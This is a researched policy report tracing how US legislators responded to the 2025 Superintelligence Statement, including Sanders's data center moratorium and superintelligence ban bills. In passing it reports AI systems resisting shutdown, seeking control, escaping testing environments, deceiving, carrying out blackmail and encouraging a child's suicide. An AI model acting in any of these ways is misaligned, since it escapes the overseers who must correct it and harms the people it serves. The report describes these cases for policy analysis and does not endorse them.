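In Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI 'Doomsday Scenario' That Worries Top Experts*, an interview published no later than August 2025, Sanders said the most important issue was who would benefit from AI. He wanted workers to share the gains, for instance through a 32-hour week without a pay cut. He called for a permanent ban on superintelligence later, in September 2026.

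Sanders turned to the possibility that humans would lose control of AI only after discussing jobs and mental health. "This is not science fiction," he said, having spoken that day to a leading expert who feared it. But he presented loss of control as a concern of knowledgeable people in the industry and did not propose a ban.

Sanders still put jobs first on 6 October 2025, sixteen days before the Statement, when he released *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025). The report was written by the minority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, where Sanders is the senior member on the Democratic side. It warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) pointed out that this figure came from a ChatGPT-based analysis. That makes it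 a shaky forecast, but it is still good evidence of what Sanders was campaigning on that month. He already took the fear of losing control of AI seriously, so the later change was mainly in what he wanted Congress to do about it.

### Had anyone called for a prohibition?

No member of Congress is known to have called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence before 22 October 2025, and probably none did. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) supports this indirectly, by describing Sanders in September 2026 as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. A less prominent member could have said something similar in a local interview or newsletter, which would be easy to miss.

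| Member | Date | Position | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Sherman (D-CA) | December 2007, text updated 2013 | Avoid creating higher intelligence, then "pause and decide" | Speech |
| Ted Lieu (D-CA) | May 2023 | Reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | Signature on an open letter |
| Ted Lieu | Spring 2024 | Fear of frontier models is not enough to legislate on | Interview |
| Jay Obernolte (R-CA) | April 2024 | Opposed licenses for frontier AI and dismissed a robot takeover | Interview |
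| Don Beyer (D-VA) | Undated, by January 2026 | Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction deserves attention | Quotation in a survey |
| Bill Foster (D-IL) | Undated, by January 2026 | Increasingly worried that AI will evolve deceptive strategies | Quotation in a survey |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-IL) | 25 June 2025 | No release of AI until it is known to be safe | Hearing statement and planned bill |
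| Jill Tokuda (D-HI) | 25 June 2025 | Any country, including the US, might lose control of AI | Hearing question |
| Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) | 25 June 2025 | Self-building AI is a red line, but the US must win the race | Hearing question |
| Neal Dunn (R-FL) | 25 June 2025 | Disturbed by blackmail and sleeper agents, wary of overregulation | Hearing question |
| Ritchie Torres (D-NY) | 25 June 2025 | The US should race China to superintelligence | Hearing statement |
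| Bernie Sanders (I-VT) | By August 2025 | Workers must benefit from AI; experts' fear of losing control is serious | Interview |
| Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) | 29 September 2025 | Mandatory testing program, with options for preventing superintelligence | Bill |
| Bernie Sanders | 6 October 2025 | AI threatens nearly 100 million jobs | Staff report |

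## How did members and staff respond in the ten weeks after its release?

At least one sitting member of Congress, Don Beyer, responded to the Statement in the week it came out. Beyer, who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, said that developers and policymakers must consider the danger its signatories had raised. No other response by a member stands out in news coverage from the rest of 2025, though reporters could easily have missed a line in the Congressional Record, a question at a hearing or a post on social media.

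Transformer's roundup for that week, *The AI midterms have already begun*, reported that Beyer had "endorsed that superintelligence statement". That seems too strong, because the words it quoted amount to a remark rather than an endorsement. The only other point in the quote was that people won't get AI's benefits for health and prosperity "if we don't account for the risks". Someone who only wanted more safety testing could have said the same. Beyer may have shown his support more clearly in a way the quote doesn't capture, for instance by posting the comment with a link to the Statement.

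The Future of Life Institute had good reason to publicize support from Congress. Its October newsletter listed famous signatories and press coverage, and its November issue, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*, added that staff from leading AI companies had signed. Neither newsletter reported a reaction from a sitting member or a congressional aide. But both also omitted Beyer's comment, so they are not a complete record.

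Little is known about how congressional staff responded to the Statement. Aides rarely comment on open letters under their own names, and an office can discuss a letter or decline to sign it without leaving a public record. Advocates sometimes describe their meetings with staff, but they have an interest in presenting those meetings as successes. Sanders's bill of March 2026, the *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes the Statement, so at least one office eventually used it. The quiet of late 2025 shows that no prominent member of Congress championed the Statement then, but it doesn't show that every office ignored it.

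### The shutdown and the chatbot bills

The Statement came out three weeks into a government shutdown that lasted from 1 October to 12 November. Speaker Mike Johnson kept the House out of session throughout, so representatives had no floor votes and hardly any hearings at which to raise the Statement while it was news.

The shutdown is only a partial explanation, because the Senate kept meeting and senators kept working on AI. On 28 October, six days after the Statement, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to keep children away from AI companion chatbots. Their September bill had defined superintelligence, and they would have been natural allies for FLI. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican who cosponsored the GUARD Act, said on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025) that it would require companies to keep minors off these chatbots and remind users that they were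 talking to a machine. She said companies could face criminal liability if a chatbot drew a child into a sexual relationship or encouraged suicide.

Chatbots were an easier subject for Congress than superintelligence because the harm had already happened and parents could testify about it. At a hearing in September, Megan Garcia had described the last night of her 14-year-old son's life, when he asked a chatbot what it would say if he could come home right now, and it answered, "Please, do my sweet king." The subject also suited Hawley politically. According to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026), he was betting that children's safety, fear for jobs and rising costs could turn Republicans against the big technology companies.

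Other members also sought action on AI's harms to children during the week of the Statement. Transformer's roundup included a bipartisan bill from John Cornyn of Texas and others to make penalties for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as severe as those for other such images. California's two senators, Adam Schiff and Alex Padilla, asked the Federal Trade Commission to look harder at the danger AI companions pose to children.

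Some senators wanted faster AI development. On 6 November, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a resolution in favor of American dominance in AI. Coons said that the country's prosperity and safety depended on winning the AI race (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). Two weeks earlier, the Statement's signatories had argued that a race to superintelligence threatened everyone's safety.

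### The second fight over state laws

From mid-November, the main AI dispute in Congress was once again whether to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, and David Sacks led an effort to put preemption into the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than six decades, so a provision in the final text is very likely to become law. *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges* (Mitchell, 2025) described opponents "scrambling to the barricades" for the second time that year.

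The White House was meanwhile preparing to act without Congress. A draft executive order dated 19 November, which Transformer published in full, would have set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration then put the draft on hold, according to LexisNexis' *State AI Law Preemption Efforts & More* (2025). Republican leaders had reportedly asked for a delay while they tried to get preemption into the defense bill.

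Supporters of blocking state AI laws failed to get the measure into the defense bill after other Republicans objected. On 2 December, Scalise told reporters that supporters were "looking at other places" to pass it, Belanger (2025) reported in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump then promised a "ONE RULE" order and warned that approval processes in 50 states would destroy AI "IN ITS INFANCY", according to StateScoop. He signed the order on 11 December. A president cannot cancel state laws by himself, so the order relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal broadband money.

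This fight forced the members who worried most about AI to defend state AI laws again, less than five months after they had defeated the moratorium on those laws in July by 99 votes to 1. That left them less time and political capital to pursue new federal limits, let alone a prohibition.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also put federal preemption of state AI laws ahead of the Statement in its November newsletter. It gave American readers a form for telling their representative to oppose preemption in the defense bill, but asked them only to sign and share the Statement. A House office that heard from FLI's supporters that month therefore probably heard about state laws.

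Mark Beall, who had signed the Statement, also spoke out against preemption. In NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*, he argued that sensible regulation would protect civil liberties and still let American companies compete with China on the most advanced AI. Far more members could accept that argument than would accept a prohibition.

### What worried members wrote about instead

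On 26 November, 81 House Democrats, led by Doris Matsui of California, wrote to the leaders of both parties opposing preemption. The letter (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025) lists deepfakes, scams, biased automated systems and risks to children online, and cites the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine as an example of a suicide encouraged by a chatbot. It does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, although four of its signers, Ted Lieu, Don Beyer, Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, had spoken or signed letters about the dangers of advanced AI.

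To show public support, the members cited a Gallup survey rather than FLI's poll, which was already five weeks old. In Gallup's survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. That figure was higher than FLI's, came from a pollster with no stake in the question and fitted the members' argument better.

The letter's signers came closest to the Statement's concerns when they praised SB 53, a new California law that requires the largest AI companies to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. In doing so, they defended one of the few American laws that deal with extreme risks, although they called it a "common-sense framework" without discussing it further.

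None of this shows much about what the 81 thought of the Statement. A letter with so many signatures can include only points that all the signers accept, and superintelligence had little to do with the provision they wanted to stop. A shorter letter of 20 November also shows little about its signers' views of the Statement. In it, Markey and Warren (2025) urged fellow Senate Democrats to oppose any defense bill containing the moratorium, and wrote about children, workers, electricity prices and the environment.

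Beyer's response to the executive order is more revealing because he wrote for himself. In *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump’s AI Order* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2025), he called the order "a terrible idea" that would create a lawless Wild West for AI companies, and said it probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states. He also argued that blocking state laws would make Congress less likely to pass its own, and that this was the order's unstated goal. He was exploring legislation with members of both parties. He accused Trump of killing "responsible safety reforms" but did not mention superintelligence, seven weeks after commenting on the Statement.

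### A cyberattack got a quicker answer

In November, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI to attack about 30 organizations, with the AI doing most of the work. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told people to wake up in a post that Common Dreams quoted. "This is going to destroy us—sooner than we think," he wrote, unless AI regulation became a national priority "tomorrow". He sounded far more alarmed than Beyer had, but he was reacting to the cyberattack, not to the Statement, which had come out three weeks earlier.

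On 2 December, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wrote to the national cyber director about the same attack, urging the director to keep coordinating with Congress and other agencies (Office of Sen. Hassan, 2025). Senators know how to respond to an incident like this because there is an official to write to and a government agency that may have been a victim, and they don't have to take a position on whether superintelligence is possible.

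### Sanders and Hinton

Bernie Sanders had more opportunities than most members to mention the Statement, because he spent much of November and December talking about AI. On 18 November, he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the Statement, at Georgetown University. His office's media advisory, *Sanders and 'Godfather of AI' to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, said they would discuss AI's effects on the country, the world economy and the working class. It also mentioned his October report on job losses.

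The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported that Hinton warned of AI agents that would try to stay in existence, seek more control and persuade people not to switch them off. Sanders talked mostly about inequality. He said the question was not whether AI is good or bad but "who controls it and who benefits from it". He meant which people would control AI, whereas Hinton doubted that anyone would. The article does not mention the Statement, but it could cover only part of the evening.

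Sanders came closer to Hinton's concern in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, an opinion piece published in The Guardian on 2 December. He wrote of "a very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. He returned to it in the last of seven groups of questions, after jobs, democracy, relationships, the environment and war, asking, "How do we stop that extraordinary threat?" He didn't mention one obvious answer, a prohibition, though more than 120,000 people had by then signed a call for one. He cited what Hinton had recently told him in person and promised that his staff would soon bring recommendations to Congress.

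Two weeks later, in a video on 16 December, he made a specific demand for a moratorium on building AI data centers. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, thought Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to call for one. According to Common Dreams, he talked about billionaires, job losses and children who get emotional support from AI. He wanted to give "democracy a chance to catch up". More than 230 environmental groups had demanded the same moratorium earlier that month, mainly because of data centers' use of water and electricity. These groups are a more likely source for the idea than the Statement, which does not ask for a halt to data centers.

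The two demands would also have different effects. A halt to data center construction would slow all kinds of AI, including the useful tools the Statement welcomes, but a company could keep trying to build superintelligence in the data centers it already had.

CNN devoted an hour to AI on 28 December, with separate interviews of Hinton and Sanders. Sanders said that "you have got to slow this process down" and that a data center moratorium would probably be one way to do it. Bowden's headline, *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, goes further than Sanders did, since he did not ask companies to stop developing AI. He did say that the "science fiction fear" of AI running the world was no longer so outrageous, and he again credited Hinton.

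The Statement did not come up in either interview on the national program, though Hinton had signed its call to prohibit superintelligence two months earlier and a senator followed him as a guest. When the host, Jake Tapper, asked Hinton what the government should do about AI, he said there were many things, and that the very least was to make big companies test their chatbots properly so that the chatbots would not encourage children to kill themselves.

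## Which bills quote or echo the Statement?

S. 4214, a bill about data centers, uses words from the Statement. Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 25 March 2026, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. In September, Sanders and Greg Casar produced a bill that comes much closer to the ban on superintelligence that the Statement asks for, but neither their announcement nor their summary mentions the Statement.

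### The quotation in S. 4214

The Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens with two lists of findings. The first contains ten warnings about AI, mostly from billionaires and chief executives. Six are about machines replacing workers. Only Geoffrey Hinton's, that there is a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping us out, is plainly about extinction. The second list covers experts and company heads who have called for regulation and "reasonable pauses" in AI development. The Statement is the last item on this list, in section 2(2)(F).

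The finding reproduces the Statement's whole demand, including both conditions for lifting the prohibition. It attributes the words to "artificial intelligence pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders". It omits the Statement's title and date, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the number of signatures. It also omits Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, so a Republican senator who read the finding would not learn from it that Bannon agreed with the demand.

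Sanders's office described FLI's 2023 pause letter in far more detail. The finding just before the one on the Statement gives the letter's title and month, puts the number of signatories at more than 1,000, names three of them and quotes the letter at length. The findings also include the net worth of five billionaires, so lack of space can't explain why the office wrote so little about the Statement.

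Bannon and Rice may be missing simply because the list covers experts and the heads of AI companies, and they are neither. Still, "other technology leaders" poorly describes a group that included Prince Harry. "Reasonable pauses" also doesn't fit the Statement's proposed prohibition well, because the prohibition has no end date.

The bill's press release, the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), doesn't mention the Statement. It cites the 2023 letter, naming Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as signatories, and then more recent remarks by Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Russell had also signed the Statement, so the office could have cited them for something much newer. But the 2023 letter suited the bill better because it urged governments to "step in and institute a moratorium"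 if the AI labs would not pause, and Sanders was proposing one. Whoever drafted the bill's findings clearly knew the Statement, but the office apparently didn't consider it one of its best arguments for the press.

### What the data center bill would do

From the day it became law, the bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. A site counts as one if it is used to develop or run AI "at scale". It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

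Because the bill covers upgrades, it is stricter than a halt to new construction alone. A company could keep training models in its existing data centers but apparently could not refit them to hold more powerful equipment.

Before building could resume, Congress would have to pass one or more further laws, and one of them would have to end the moratorium expressly. Those laws would have to ensure that:

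- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the wealth that AI creates, with policies in place to prevent job losses;
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and the communities they affect can approve or reject them.

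These conditions differ from the Statement's. Scientists would have no formal say in when the moratorium ended. The closest match to "strong public buy-in" is the local veto, which would let a town refuse a data center but not decide whether superintelligence is built. The word "superintelligence" appears only in the nonbinding findings, in quotations from the Statement and from OpenAI's Sam Altman. Once Congress had met every condition, OpenAI could build superintelligence in a unionized data center with clean power, provided that the government approved the product before release.

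The bill would require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have AI laws that also guarantee union jobs and a local veto, so this would probably stop nearly all such exports.

Enforcement at home looks weak by comparison. The bill sets no fines or prison terms. The Energy Department could subpoena companies, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. It would also publish quarterly reports on each data center's water and energy use, noise and wages.

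Sanders introduced the bill without cosponsors. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, had sponsored the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

### Ocasio-Cortez and her nine cosponsors

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), H.R. 9442, on 24 June. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, presumably because of the export controls, to the Foreign Affairs Committee.

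The House text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* that her office posted repeats the Senate bill's finding about the Statement word for word. It also repeats the Senate bill's figure for Elon Musk's net worth, $826.6 billion "as of the date of introduction", although the House bill was introduced three months later. Her staff seem to have copied the findings without revisiting them, so Sanders's office alone probably chose to quote the Statement.

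The Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez listed nine cosponsors, all of them Democrats:

- André Carson of Indiana
- Steve Cohen of Tennessee
- Jesús "Chuy" García of Illinois
- Dan Goldman of New York
- Adelita Grijalva of Arizona
- Jim McGovern of Massachusetts
- Terri Sewell of Alabama
- Rashida Tlaib of Michigan
- Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey

At least eleven members of Congress, including Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, have sponsored or cosponsored a bill that quotes the Statement. Their support is weak evidence of what they think about superintelligence. Ocasio-Cortez argued for the bill mainly by citing government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity costs, though she also spoke of the "existential harm" that AI poses to society. A member could easily cosponsor the bill because of electricity costs alone. The House Democrats with the longest records of worrying about advanced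 AI, Ted Lieu, Don Beyer, Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, were not among the original cosponsors.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. The Senate bill is S. 5493. Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, leads the effort in the House. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) named no other sponsors.

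The announcement from Sen. Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, bases its case on recent incidents of AI systems escaping their developers' control. It also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their systems became too dangerous, and presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises. Neither the announcement nor the sponsors' one-page summary mentions the Statement or FLI.

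These omissions are weaker evidence than they look, because the March press release also left out the Statement even though the bill quoted it. But the sponsors of the ban had an obvious reason to cite a call for prohibition, and they cited the companies instead. This suggests that the ban echoes the Statement rather than responding to it directly.

The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it were poor at everything else.

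Another clause would ban AI systems well short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, explains that the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, even if the company kept it internal. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also mentions a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

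Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters a great deal to a company whose system can modify itself. Reason's account is probably more reliable, because it quotes the bill's text and Casar himself described this part of the bill as a ban. A company might still be able to keep a system after removing the forbidden trait, since Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the new federal agency the job of supervising "the removal of dangerous capabilities".

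The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. That is a tenth of the threshold for mandatory testing in Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill of September 2025. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This part of the bill is therefore closer to the 2023 pause letter, which used GPT-4 as its threshold, than to the Statement.

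The pause would start immediately and last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor the most capable systems throughout their lifecycles and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

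People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compared to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, recklessness would be enough for a conviction, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to build something forbidden. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means losing their charter or being dissolved.

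Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Casar is already planning for the next Congress. On the podcast *Machine Gods* in November, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thought that some Republicans might support it. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which, as Reason noted, mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

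A skinny bill would move further from the Statement's wording, because it would forbid only one way of building superintelligence, while the Statement opposes superintelligence however a company builds it.

### Where the definition came from

The ban's definition of superintelligence seems to be based more on Hawley and Blumenthal's earlier Senate bill than on FLI's stricter wording. On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar described the definition as covering AI that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their description shows no sign of FLI's wording. The Senate bill has the same "match or exceed" standard and the same provision for easy modification, so Sanders and Casar's staff probably worked from it.

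The definition then became narrower. Under the text released on 23 September, as Stan describes it, AI has to beat human performance rather than match it, and in "most" domains rather than a "broad range". A system that equaled people at everything would have met the summary's definition but not the later one, unless it could also disempower humanity.

In a television clip that Grabien posted as *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar gave another definition of superintelligence, describing it as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". This definition depends on whether people can control a system rather than on how capable it is. It would exclude a highly capable system that people could reliably turn off, though the bill would still ban that system for outperforming people. Casar's definition is easier to explain to voters and closer to the reason most supporters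 give for wanting a ban.

### The Statement beside the two bills

| | The Statement | Data center bill (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would stop | Development of superintelligence | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Superintelligence, systems with precursor traits and, for a time, other advanced AI |
| Definition of superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | None | Beats humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
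| Duration | Until both conditions are met | Until Congress ends it by law | Permanent for superintelligence, temporary for the pause |
| Conditions for lifting | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | New laws on AI safety, workers and data centers | None for the ban; the pause ends once the new department is staffed and has set rules |
| Enforcement | None specified | Subpoenas, inspections and limits on future permits | Up to 20 years in prison and the "corporate death penalty" |
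| International reach | None specified | No hardware exports for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws | US policy of seeking a worldwide ban, backed by export controls |

The Statement and the bill differ most in what would happen if safety research succeeded. If nearly all AI scientists came to agree that a company could build superintelligence safely, and most of the public wanted it to, the Statement's prohibition would end. The bill's would stay in force until Congress repealed it, and a minority of senators could block the repeal with a filibuster. Stuart Russell's description of the Statement as not a ban in the usual sense would therefore hardly fit the bill.

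The difference is mostly theoretical for now, because neither of the Statement's conditions has been met. A signatory could support the permanent ban today and ask for a way to lift it later. A signatory might object sooner to the pause on advanced AI, because it would interrupt work on systems that the Statement does not cover. Casar stressed to reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs".

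The bill fills a gap in international reach that critics of the Statement had pointed out. Roll Call reported that the new department would have to work with the State Department to pursue agreements against superintelligence. The American ban would not depend on those agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international deal.

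### A model that is expert at mathematics and programming

These texts differ in practice. Suppose a company trains a model that matches human experts in mathematics and programming but is mediocre at legal reasoning, negotiation and much else.

The model is clearly not superintelligence as the Statement defines it. It equals the experts in two fields, but it would need to outperform every human by a significant margin in nearly all fields. The looser definition in FLI's press release would not cover it either.

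The model also doesn't meet the ban's main definition, because it doesn't beat people in most domains. The company's lawyers would have had a harder time under the 3 September wording, which only required a model to match people. A prosecutor could have argued that mathematics and programming, with all the work that people do by writing software, make up "a broad range" of tasks. The bill's other definition covers models that could disempower humanity. Expert programming would help this model do that, but it would also need skills it lacks.

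The company would probably still be breaking the law because of the precursor clause. Much of AI research is writing code, running experiments and working out the mathematics behind them. A model that matches experts at these tasks could very likely "greatly accelerate" the research. If so, the bill would forbid the company from building it, owning it or using it in-house, even though the model is nowhere near superintelligence under either definition.

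On Zvi Mowshowitz's narrow reading, the Statement might still restrict having thousands of copies of the model design their own successors. Unlike selling the model to accountants, that use could have a substantial chance of leading directly to superintelligence.

The example is close to the present state of AI. The sponsors wrote in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Reason concluded from this that their bill would outlaw systems already in use. Reason also cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

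The other two bills would leave the model legal. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would at most require the company to take part in federal testing. Under Sanders's data center bill, the company could train and sell the model but could not expand the data centers that ran it.

### Milder bills about the same danger

Other members with similar fears have proposed much less than a prohibition. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, want to monitor how well the most advanced AI systems can do AI research on their own. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, names superintelligence as the danger and cites an AI system that had broken out of its testing environment the month before, a more immediate prompt than the Statement.

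On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams pointed out that the guidelines would be voluntary.

Rep. Brad Sherman's bill is about research. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* (Office of Rep. Sherman) warns that AI could become a "creature" with its own objectives, and that almost nobody is studying how to prevent this. Sherman was making the same argument about "ambitious" machines in 2007, so he did not get it from the Statement.

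## Did any legislator change a stated position because of the Statement?

No member of Congress is known to have changed position because of the Statement. Bernie Sanders comes closest. In October 2025 he had no policy against superintelligence. He then introduced a bill that quotes the Statement, and by May 2026 he wanted a treaty to ban superintelligence. But he credits other people and events for his views.

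To count as a change caused by the Statement, a case has to pass three tests:

1. The member had a position on record before 22 October 2025.
2. The member took a different position afterwards. Repeating an old view more loudly, or turning it into a bill, doesn't count.
3. Something ties the change to the Statement. The member might say so or quote the Statement in support of the new position, or the change might come at a time that no other event explains better.

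The third test will miss some influence, because a senator can be persuaded by an open letter and never mention it. "Not linked" therefore means there is no good public evidence of a link.

| Member | Before the Statement | Afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | Workers must share AI's gains; loss of control is a serious fear | Data center moratorium, then a permanent ban on superintelligence | Changed but not linked |
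| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | No known position on superintelligence | Sponsors the House data center bill, which quotes the Statement | Unknown |
| Greg Casar | No known position on superintelligence | Hearings, then a permanent ban | Unknown |
| Josh Hawley | Mandatory federal testing | The same bill | Unchanged |
| Richard Blumenthal | Mandatory federal testing | The same bill | Unchanged |
| Chris Murphy | No dated position on superintelligence | Alarm over an AI cyberattack | Unknown |
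| Raja Krishnamoorthi | No release of AI until it is known to be safe | No known new position | Unknown |
| Ted Lieu | Fear alone does not justify a law | A mandatory off switch for powerful AI | Changed but not linked |
| Nathaniel Moran | Self-building AI is a red line, but the US must win the race | A mandatory off switch, while AI keeps advancing | Unchanged |

### Sanders moves from ownership to data centers

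On 24 October, two days after the Statement came out, Axios (2025) reported that Sanders had answered "I do" when asked on *The Axios Show* whether the government should break up OpenAI. He listed many worries about AI, including lost jobs, AI companions, and superintelligent AI that could take over. But a breakup is quite different from what the Statement asked for, because it would change who owns AI while leaving each of the smaller companies free to build superintelligence. Axios may have recorded the interview before 22 October, so it is better evidence of Sanders's starting position than of his reaction to the Statement.

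Sanders first changed his position on 16 December, when he called for a moratorium on new data centers. The Guardian's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* treated this as support for the environmental groups' demand. In a later interview with the journalist Katie Drummond, reposted by TraeAI, he said he had pushed for the moratorium because the richest people in the world were driving AI and cared little about ordinary people. He has made similar arguments about other industries for decades.

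Over the winter, Sen. Bernie Sanders gave more weight to the fear of losing control of AI. On 23 February 2026, after Denver announced its own data center moratorium, his office issued a statement giving three reasons for a national one: the strain on land, water and electricity, the loss of tens of millions of jobs, and the fear among experts that AI could escape human control.

Two days later he went further in a Senate speech (Congressional Record, 2026), saying that superintelligent AI could "pose an existential threat to the human race" and that nobody should want to win a race to build an AI that destroys the planet. He said that many experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, had told him there was a real chance of humans losing control. Researchers he had recently met in California had compared the companies to people building a plane while flying it. Gambino reports in *‘Slow this thing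 down’* that, after a series of meetings with industry leaders in California, he had told an audience at Stanford that he wanted to "slow this thing down".

Sanders doesn't mention the Statement in the speech, and the only law he calls for is the data center moratorium. He introduced that bill a month later and quoted the Statement in its findings. By then he had wanted the moratorium for three months and had been talking about loss of control since at least August 2025. His staff were most likely looking for expert support for a decision he had already made.

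That spring Sanders kept citing older letters. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, his Wall Street Journal article arguing for the bill, cited Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the 2023 pause letter. It also cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 65% of Americans opposed new data centers in their community, which explains the appeal of a moratorium better than any open letter does. He may have preferred the 2023 letters because AI company leaders had signed them but not the Statement, which let him quote the industry against itself.

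### He asks for a ban in May 2026

On 29 April, Sanders hosted a panel at the Capitol with two researchers from North America and, by video, two from China. The panelists included FLI's president, Max Tegmark. According to FindTube's machine-generated transcript, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, Sanders read aloud from both 2023 letters and introduced Tegmark as the organizer of the first, but didn't mention the Statement.

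Another panelist, Zeng Yi, brought up "the super intelligence statement" in his first answer and named Tegmark among the people behind it. Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, said that nobody yet had scientific evidence of how to keep superintelligence safe, so development should stop. Sanders replied by summing up the danger, that AI "could escape us with calamitous impacts", and moved on to the next speaker.

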